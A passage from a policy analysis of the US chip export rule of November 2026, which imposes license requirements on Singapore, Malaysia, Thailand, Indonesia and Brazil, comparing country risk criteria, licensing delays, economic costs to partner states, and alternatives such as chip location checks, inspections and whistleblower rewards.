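- Governments can dispute the source. Freedom House historically received US government funding, which President Trump has sharply reduced, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index*. Freedom House says donations now pay for all of *Freedom in the World*. A foreign government might still call the scores American propaganda, while a US administration might reject them because its own country had been marked down.

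### Five countries compared

The table applies the four tests to Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil, the UAE and Taiwan, a US partner that BIS has not named as a diversion risk. A country is high-risk on records if a prosecution, seizure or traced shipment places suspect AI servers there. The capacity and exposure levels are judgments based on public evidence. They use more recent facts than the Peddling Peril Index, which predates Malaysia's chip permits. The conduct levels follow *Freedom in the World*, with Free as low risk, Partly Free as medium and Not Free as high. The scores come from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*, which gives the 2025 figures for internet freedom.

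| | Singapore | Malaysia | Brazil | UAE | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | High: fraud charges, Megaspeed inquiry | High: two seizures, Shanghai rack | Low: no public case | Medium: many cases involving Iran | High: alleged stop for Super Micro servers |
| Capacity | Low risk: strong controls | Medium: chip permits only since 2025 | Medium: in two of the four export-control arrangements | Medium: law since 2007, slow early enforcement | Low risk: BIS trusted its safeguards in 2025 |
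| Exposure | High: major chip importer | High: major chip importer | Medium: fast data center growth | High: trading hub, very large AI site planned | High: makes most Nvidia products |
| *Freedom in the World* | 48 | 53 | 73 | 18 | 93 |
| *Freedom on the Net* | 53 | 60 | 65 | 28 | 79 |
| Users' rights (out of 40) | 17 | 20 | 19 | 5 | 26 |
| Conduct | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| US terms for advanced chips | License, case-by-case review | License, case-by-case review | License, case-by-case review | No license for approved recipients; presumption of approval for most others | No license for ordinary buyers |

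Malaysia is the easiest listing to defend because it is high-risk on both records and exposure. Brazil is not high-risk on any test, yet it faces the same terms as Malaysia. Brazilian buyers also face stricter review than buyers in the UAE, which does worse than Brazil on records, exposure and conduct.

Singapore and Taiwan get the same results on the tests of records, capacity and exposure, but only Singapore is on the list. There are practical reasons to treat them differently. The chips are made in Taiwan, so licensing every delivery there would slow the supply of servers to the whole world. The Taiwanese part of the Super Micro case also concerns an American company's own facilities and staff, not local customers. Still, Singapore could offer a similar defense, because its companies often sign orders for chips that go straight to other countries. BIS has not published its criteria, so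 Singapore's government cannot tell whether the agency considered this.

Conduct explains even less about the actual terms. A&O Shearman reports that BIS kept the presumption of approval for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, as well as for the UAE. Here are the scores of three countries that benefit, followed by the five that BIS singled out in November:

| Country | *Freedom in the World* score, 2026 | Review of ordinary applications |
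|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | Presumption of approval |
| UAE | 18 | Presumption of approval |
| Vietnam | 20 | Presumption of approval |
| Thailand | 33 | Case by case |
| Singapore | 48 | Case by case |
| Malaysia | 53 | Case by case |
| Indonesia | 56 | Case by case |
| Brazil | 73 | Case by case |

Every country in the stricter group scores higher than every country in the easier one. BIS probably did not intend this, since it wrote the two sets of terms three years apart. But the result would be hard to defend to anyone who thinks export controls should also protect human rights.

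Vietnam is an odd case even on diversion alone, because the shipping records C4ADS found are stronger evidence than any published about Brazil.

Adding the four results into a single score would make matters worse, because the UAE could raise its total by hiring customs officers while its security services kept spying on journalists. Officials would do better to use records and capacity to set conditions to prevent diversion, and conduct to decide which government agencies may buy chips and for what purposes.

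### Three faults in country ratings

Countries that investigate more will find more cases. Suppose two countries each import 100,000 chips. Smugglers divert 5,000 of them from the first country, which inspects 40% of shipments at random, and 10,000 from the second, which inspects 5%. If inspections catch every diverted chip in the shipments they cover, the first country would find about 2,000 diverted chips and the second about 500.

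| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips diverted | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Chips inspected | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Diverted chips found | 2,000 | 500 |
| Share of inspected chips that were diverted | 5% | 10% |

Suppose Country A has half as much smuggling as Country B but four times as many known cases because it inspects more shipments. Dividing the cases by the number of inspections would correct the ranking if inspections were random. But customs officers choose suspicious shipments, so the share of inspected shipments that turn out to be smuggled is usually higher than the true rate, especially if the officers have good intelligence. A fair comparison would need some random checks.

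This fault may already affect the listed countries. In April 2025 Singapore warned companies not to use the city-state to evade other countries' chip controls, in an advisory that the trade journal WorldECR (2025) called unprecedented. It then continued to prosecute cases. In 2026 Malaysian customs found servers in transit, a type of shipment the new permits cover. If BIS counted those cases against the two governments, it gave other governments a reason to look less carefully for smuggling. BIS could instead treat smuggling that a government uncovers itself as evidence of enforcement capacity, and smuggling that others uncover as evidence of risk.

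Large imports can also make a country look riskier than it is. If a country imports 200,000 chips and smugglers divert 2%, it loses 4,000. If another imports 20,000 and smugglers divert 15%, it loses 3,000. The larger importer is the better place to send extra inspectors, because more chips are going missing there. But officials need the diversion rate to decide whom to suspect, and any one buyer in the larger importer is much less likely to be a smuggler. A country-wide license requirement there would burden the buyers of 196,000 chips that nobody diverted.

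Political favor is harder to correct with arithmetic because officials can apply a test properly and then ignore the result. The UAE's upgrade in July 2026 owed more to war and investment than to any measure of diversion. Favor can also spare companies, as when the administration held off on listing DeepSeek and other Chinese firms. CNAS (2025) warned that bargaining over controls creates the impression that national security can be "traded away for commercial gain". It urged Washington to make clear which controls are not negotiable and to apply them consistently. Exporters and partner governments that believe they can bargain for better terms have more reason to spend money on lobbying instead of compliance.

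### Getting on and off the list

A fair process would start with published criteria that include weights or minimum levels, which the State Department's memorandum on guns lacked. The criteria should also state whether the concern is diversion or misuse, because the remedies differ.

The country should then see the evidence, or at least a summary, and have time to reply. For the gun list, only US embassies had that chance, and the countries' own officials might have caught more mistakes. A reply from Brazil could show whether Huawei's cloud business there has access to restricted chips.

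Advance notice lets buyers rush orders through before the terms change. BIS could reduce this by imposing temporary license requirements, limited to a few months, while the country replies. Albright and colleagues suggest using the notice period to put pressure on countries. They want supplier governments to issue draft rules naming "destinations of diversion concern", based on the 2007 criteria, while offering those countries technical help and closer cooperation. Countries that did not act would then face more license requirements, fewer exemptions and more thorough checks on buyers. Albright and colleagues count the 2007 threat as a success, although the UAE had already begun drafting its law.

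Every listing should also expire on a set date unless officials renew it and give their reasons. An annual review, like the one the State Department planned for the gun list, is weaker because officials can leave a country on the list without defending that decision.

A country should be able to get off the list by doing things its government can control. For Malaysia, these might be letting US officials visit data centers when they ask, prosecuting the people behind the seized servers, and accounting for most of the imported chips in a random sample. Requiring an end to all smuggling would be unfair, since no country has managed it. A&O Shearman describes how the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the November 2026 rule, but mentions no procedure for removing them. Officials consider a country's controls when they review license applications, so better controls should help individual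 applications, but a country could improve for years and still be on the list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could publish much of the evidence without a new law. Congress already requires it to report every year on the effects of its controls, as it did in its *FY 2025 Annual Report*. A table of inspections, failures and refused visits for each country would let outsiders check whether the list of high-risk countries matched the record.

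### Would openness help smugglers or tie diplomats' hands?

Publishing the criteria for high-risk countries would help smugglers much less than publishing rules about individual transactions. If BIS published the order size that triggers an inspection, smugglers would order slightly less, but they cannot do anything about Thailand's prosecution rate. The list of countries is far more useful to them than the criteria, since it shows where they can buy without a license, and BIS has to publish the list anyway.

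In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published warning signs of chip diversion so that exporters could recognize them, accepting some risk that smugglers would read them too. WorldECR counted 11 signs that concerned customers' behavior.

Sharing evidence is riskier than publishing criteria. A corrupt official could warn the suspects, and details of a shipment might expose an informant. Congress allowed for this in the 2010 Iran sanctions law by letting the intelligence report on diversion stay classified. BIS could withhold names and sources but still tell a government roughly how many chips it believed were missing and what kind of company had bought them. If that would endanger an investigation, officials could wait to share this information until they had made arrests.

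The diplomatic objection is stronger. Export terms are useful in negotiations partly because officials can change them. According to the law firm Foley's *When Trade Becomes National Security*, the 2025 US National Security Strategy links favorable commercial treatment and technology sharing to partners' alignment with US export controls. Fixed criteria might force Washington to list a close ally during a crisis, or prevent it from rewarding a country that had helped in a war. Taiwan's results show that such a problem could arise soon after the criteria were published.

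But leverage also depends on clear terms. A government that does not know why it is on the list cannot offer the right concession, and one that expects political favors to decide its status will offer investment instead of better customs checks. Officials can keep their flexibility by separating a country's rating from the decision to apply stricter terms. BIS would publish the rating that the evidence supports, and the President could waive the stricter terms for a limited time, with a public reason, which for the UAE might be its help against Iran. Congress and other governments could then argue about whether that help was worth the added risk, and Brazil could ask for the same treatment.

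## What stricter conditions cost partner states

The November 2026 rule makes honest Malaysian buyers wait for a license because someone else might smuggle chips. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many smugglers the requirement stops, how long honest buyers wait, and whether a narrower measure would work as well. The rule took effect only on November 19, so much of the evidence comes from financial markets, licensing records, and Malaysia's earlier attempts to control re-exports.

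### Reactions from the five governments and China

The day after BIS released the rule, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, spoke with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to US technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, but neither side has explained what that would involve. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has offered to help the United States check companies in Singapore. On December 1, Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, promised that reliable partners would keep their access, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. His department does not issue chip licenses, so buyers in Singapore still have to wait for BIS.

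Teo also described a lack of cooperation in the other direction. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was interested in the same company. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Singapore then sought help checking Megaspeed's declarations about its servers, but got very little information from Super Micro, which it believed had taken part in the deals. BIS now judges license applications partly by how well the buyer's government cooperates with BIS.

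Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centers to comply and asked Washington to explain how licensing would work. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that her government was "prepared" and would examine data centers more closely because it did not want to be a transshipment hub (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

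Indonesia offered technical talks while it reviewed the rule. Analysts in Jakarta expect foreign investors to become more cautious and perhaps to postpone final decisions until they understand the licensing terms, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*. Indonesia is also the only one of the four Southeast Asian countries without dedicated strategic trade controls, so a company there might re-export an imported chip without clear legal consequences. That is a better reason for listing the country than the size of its imports. Another reason is what Indonesian officials found earlier in 2026 when they raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary in an inquiry requested by the FBI. The server racks were unused and had no graphics processors, which suggests that the chips were never installed there but does not show where they went.

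Brazil set up a task force to measure the rule's effects. Its government did not rule out negotiating or contesting the rule, but officials showed little alarm, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. They acknowledged that US control over the supply of advanced chips gives Washington great influence. Other countries' mild reactions probably reflect dependence on that supply more than agreement with BIS.

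China's foreign ministry accused Washington of misusing export controls, and its commerce ministry hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. Partner governments may therefore face pressure from both Washington and Beijing. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved about 60 billion ringgit of investment from the United States and about 38 billion from China.

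### The advantage for US cloud companies

Suppose a bank in Kuala Lumpur wants to rent 500 H100s, and Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company both bid for the contract. Microsoft's supplier can ship the chips immediately under the US exemption. The Malaysian company has to wait for a license, so it can't promise a delivery date, and its lender can't be sure the machines it is financing will arrive. The bank has good reason to choose Microsoft even if the local offer is cheaper.

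Exame reports that a software association representing about 2,000 companies in Brazil warned that the rule could create unequal competition between Brazilian firms and US subsidiaries. The exemption benefits the owners of the three largest American cloud services, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. It does not help a Japanese or German cloud company operating in Malaysia, although BIS counts Japan and Germany among its most trusted partners.

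Within a listed country, some businesses lose much less than others. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect data center demand to stay strong but shift toward American customers and operators without links to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Malaysian construction firms should be fairly safe because most of their clients are US cloud companies. Local operators that want to own the chips are in a weaker position. Dyah Ayu, an economist at the Indonesian research center CELIOS, told CNA that domestic operators could end up as mere customers of global providers.

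Even if US-owned companies are a lower risk, BIS could have given local companies a way to earn the same treatment, for example by accepting inspections and reporting their chips monthly. Without that option, a Malaysian company with an excellent record remains at a disadvantage because of where its owners are based.

### Investment in Southeast Asia

Malaysia probably has the most to lose. It has approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($95 billion) of data center investment since 2021, according to The Standard's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data center boom, shares slump* (2026). Of its 117 approved data centers, 55 were operating in November 2026. In February, Thailand had 42 data centers representing about $22.6 billion of investment.

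CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the US restrictions could cut Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. That case assumes six months of disruption to data centers and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so even this loss would be small for the country as a whole, though much harder on the companies involved.

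The first disruption came from suppliers, not license refusals. Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro to stop shipping its servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to people cited in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story. It was unclear how long the halt would last. An executive at a cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for a license, though the 90-day deadline for serving Chinese customers had already started.

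BIS's listing of Malaysia costs the country less than the headlines imply, because these losses have several causes. Shares in YTL Power, a Malaysian partner of Nvidia, fell by an eighth in the week of November 10, before BIS released the rule, as investors worried about the company's exposure to Megaspeed. They fell by nearly another tenth the day after the release. About half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. If operators lose those customers, it will be mainly because of the worldwide control on renting chips to Chinese companies, which would still apply if BIS took Malaysia off its list.

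Some of the Chinese demand may also move elsewhere. Chinese companies can still lease data centers in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. If they did, Malaysia would lose business, but China would still have the computing power.

### How long a license takes

Average processing times have risen sharply since 2023, while BIS has handled fewer applications.

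| | Applications processed | Average processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days |
| Calendar year 2024 | Not given with the average | 60 days |
| Calendar year 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 days |

The 2023 figures come from a Reuters story in Malay Mail, *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025), and the later ones from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS notes that its 2025 average was well within the 90-day legal limit and included a 43-day government shutdown. By these figures, most of the slowdown happened before the Trump administration took office, although its critics often compare 2025 directly with 2023.

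The average can hide the worst delays because it covers only applications that officials have decided. If officials decided 90 applications in 40 days each and left ten others waiting for a year, the average would still be 40 days. In August 2026 the US-China Business Council, a trade group, surveyed 31 American companies that sell to China, and 95% reported delays. Some applications had been pending for one to two years, according to the council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). Applications for China are among the most sensitive, so a Singaporean bank should expect a shorter wait. The chip industry's data on exports to allies may be a better guide. Licenses for exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside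 Commerce Department* (2026).

Part of the problem is who makes the decisions. One current and two former BIS employees told NPR that Kessler personally screened every application for fear of a wrong decision, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). A BIS spokesperson had earlier defended Kessler as "restoring integrity" to the bureau, and the Commerce Department said it would no longer rubber-stamp risky applications.

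Staffing is another constraint. Lawmakers wrote in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in July that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff. That figure is for the whole department, and BIS says it is greatly expanding its enforcement staff. A 2025 GAO review found that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, although its workload had grown significantly (described in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says*, 2025). The November rule adds applications from five countries to that workload.

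BIS carried out 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, an average of about 25 per country across all the goods it controls. Only 54 took place before officials decided on a license, roughly one for every 565 applications processed. Officials therefore mostly review documents when deciding on licenses. They may notice that a buyer has no data center or no plausible customers, but they rarely visit the buyer before deciding.

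### An illustrative calculation

Suppose companies in a listed country order 100,000 chips, smugglers would divert 5% of them without licensing, and licensing stops half of that diversion. Licensing would then keep 2,500 chips from smugglers and delay 95,000 lawful ones, or 38 for each diversion it prevents. These numbers are invented to show how the tradeoff varies, because nobody has reliably measured the diversion rate in any of the five countries.

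The loss to lawful buyers depends as much on how long chips are delayed as on how many are delayed. A buyer loses one chip-year of use when one chip arrives a year late or when 12 chips each arrive a month late. The last three columns of the table show how many chip-years lawful buyers lose for each diverted chip that licensing stops.

| Diversion rate | Diverted chips stopped | Lawful chips delayed | Chip-years lost, 38-day delay | Chip-years lost, 62-day delay | Chip-years lost, one-year delay |
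|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 99,000 | 20.6 | 33.6 | 198 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 95,000 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 38 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 80,000 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 8 |

If a smuggled chip would work in China for four years, stopping it denies its users four years of use. At a 5% diversion rate and a 38-day delay, lawful buyers lose about as much use as the requirement denies to users of smuggled chips. If the delay is 62 days, the requirement is justified only if Washington values a year of denied use at least roughly 1.6 times as highly as a year of lawful use. At a 20% diversion rate, the requirement is worthwhile at either delay, but it would not be if the delay reached a year. Faster processing would therefore reduce the loss to lawful buyers without allowing more smuggling, provided officials still checked as carefully.

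The United States gets most of the security benefit and buyers in the partner country face most of the delay, so the two governments could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the rule.

The US exemption reduces the number of lawful chips that licensing delays. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 chips go to US-owned companies, and all the diversion happens among the other 40,000. Licensing still stops 2,500 diverted chips but delays only 35,000 lawful ones, or 14 for each diverted chip it stops. However, local and other foreign companies bear the whole delay.

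The assumption that licensing stops half of the diversion may be generous. If it stopped only a tenth, the cost for each diverted chip stopped would be five times as high. Smugglers might also move their orders to a country such as India, where buyers did not need a license, so a chip stopped in Malaysia might still reach China. But a buyer who applies while its data center is under construction may lose no time. The calculation also leaves out the value to investigators of knowing who the buyers are.

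### Would buyers turn to Huawei?

In September 2026, Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project meant to give it more control over national data. It would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, a Bloomberg story in The Business Times. Malaysia's interest came two months before the November rule, so the rule cannot have caused it, though concern about depending on Washington may have contributed. The project is also small, at less than 2% of the 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year.

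Huawei had limited supplies to offer. Its more advanced Ascend 950 chips were still in limited production in September. In mid-2025 a senior US official estimated that the company could make only 200,000 AI chips that year, when demand in China exceeded a million, according to Bangkok Post's *Huawei seeks AI chip customers in Middle East, Thailand*. The estimate excluded 2.9 million Ascend 910B dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, that Huawei had obtained from Taiwan's TSMC. Huawei was then offering foreign customers only a few thousand older chips each and had not completed any deals. Its output has probably grown since, but the 2025 figures don't show by how much.

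Buyers also have other reasons to hesitate over Huawei's chips. The chips are still far behind Nvidia's, and US officials warned in 2025 that using the Ascend 910C anywhere could violate US export rules. Even Chinese companies, which have the easiest access to Huawei's products, sought licenses for hundreds of thousands of American chips in 2026. For a Thai or Brazilian company that can't get its own Nvidia servers, renting from an American cloud provider is easier than switching to Huawei.

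In the long run, the rule may strengthen Chinese suppliers by giving them more customers at home. Shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose 7% the day after BIS released the rule. The rise shows that investors found this plausible, but it is not evidence that SMIC can produce more chips. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint expected a severe short-term shortage of computing power for Chinese companies, followed by more investment in domestic chips.

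### Did US pressure improve enforcement in Malaysia?

Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of US-origin AI chips in July 2025. Customs officers have since seized two shipments of servers in transit, which is some evidence of closer attention. But both seizures involved suspicious cargo at the airport, and officers might have stopped some of it for false paperwork even without the new rule.

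Gigabyte delivered the Shanghai rack to a Malaysian customer as a sample unit in late 2025, after the permit requirement began, so someone apparently took it out of Malaysia despite the rule. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said Malaysia had not approved the shipments in question. According to The Rakyat Post, the government also acknowledged that it lacked specific laws to stop physical re-exports, which is hard to reconcile with the permit requirement.

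The main weakness is that Malaysia controls chips when they leave but does not require a license to import them, so officials have no list of what should still be in the country. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari told parliament on December 1, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." If a smuggler labels a server as ordinary computer parts, customs officers have no record that would show a machine is missing.

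A new disclosure duty for data centers could fill part of that gap. On November 12, 2026, amid the scandal over Megaspeed and four days before BIS released its rule, Johari announced that data centers would have to report their electricity use and the number of graphics processors they import. The duty will cover only processors subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A separate data center bill should reach parliament in 2027. The duty could not yet have improved enforcement by late November, because Malaysia was still introducing it and had no details of operators' Chinese customers. Operators that only rent out buildings and power may not know who uses the chips inside.

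US pressure has therefore had a clearer effect on Malaysia's rules than on its results, much as it did in the UAE after 2007. Malaysia adopted a permit requirement, but BIS still put it on the same list as Indonesia, which had no comparable system. Other governments may now have less reason to act early if they expect to be listed anyway.

Washington could help by sharing what it learns. License applications and the monthly reports on US-owned sites will give BIS the names of companies receiving chips in Malaysia, with quantities and dates. Malaysian customs officers could compare those records with export declarations. Both Malaysia and Singapore have asked American authorities or companies for this kind of information, and supplying it would not delay lawful shipments.

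### Checking where chips are

A location check could reveal a smuggled chip without making every buyer wait for a license. One method, which BIS suggested in the Diffusion Rule, times how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal travels both ways. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply that quickly.

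A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but it would then stop responding, and investigators would know which buyer to visit. A more skilled smuggler might try to copy the secret key that identifies the chip and use another device to respond in its place. The method is therefore only as reliable as the protection of the key. It also does not work on older chips that lack the necessary software or hardware.

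The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require a location mechanism in advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, which might have obliged Nvidia to tell BIS about chips it could not find at Megaspeed's sites. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

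The Senate then included the bill in its version of the annual defense authorization act. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on December 3 to include it in the final package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed the act every year for the last half century, so the bill was likely to become law.

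Location checks, like chip counts, do nothing to stop misuse, and they don't stop remote access either. Helberg told reporters that knowing where a chip is "answers only half the question", because someone on the other side of the world may be using it.

### Vetting, inspecting and blacklisting companies

Singapore's talks on trusted access could lead to an approved-buyer list like the UAE's. Vetting would be easier there than in many places because Singapore's companies are well documented. If BIS made approval depend on how buyers use their chips, Singapore's list, unlike the UAE's, could also address misuse.

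Inspections after delivery put most of the burden on the companies that officials visit. The Indonesian raid shows that a visit can reveal a lot, since even an inspector who knows little about chips can spot empty racks. But inspectors need to check serial numbers as well as count the machines, because a dishonest buyer can fill the racks with dummy or borrowed ones. Random visits would also help officials estimate the diversion rate, which they need to judge whether country-wide licensing is worthwhile.

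Action against a single company spares its competitors. After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia's investment agency told data centers not to host or serve them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). This extended the US measure to services that BIS had not controlled. Although company listings usually come late and smugglers can set up new companies, listings can address misuse directly, as when BIS listed police bureaus in Xinjiang.

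Rewards for informants could bring cases forward sooner. The Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a fine of $252 million, which BIS imposed on the equipment maker Applied Materials in 2026, the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million. Employees are often the only people who know that an end-user statement is false. Singapore's Aperia inquiry began with an anonymous tip.

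| Measure | Diversion | Remote access | Misuse by the buyer | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country-wide license | Depends on the quality of review | Only if officials attach conditions | Officials can consider it | Buyers without a US parent |
| Location checks | Reveal missing chips | No | No | Chip makers |
| Approved-buyer list | Works if vetting is good | Only if approval limits customers | Only if approval limits uses | Buyers not yet approved |
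| Inspections | Find missing chips after delivery | Partly, through customer records | Rarely | Inspectors and the companies they visit |
| Action against single companies | Stops sales to known smugglers | Yes, for listed companies | Yes, for listed agencies | Listed companies and their partners |
| Whistleblower rewards | Yes, if an insider comes forward | Yes, if the access breaks a rule | Only if the misuse breaks an export rule | Companies that break the rules |

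If diversion were the only concern, location checks and random inspections could replace much of the licensing in a country with few known diversion cases, such as Brazil. But replacing licenses entirely would also end human rights review of the sales, as it did for the UAE's security services in July 2026. BIS could keep the license requirement for police, military and intelligence buyers while relaxing it for hospitals, banks and universities.
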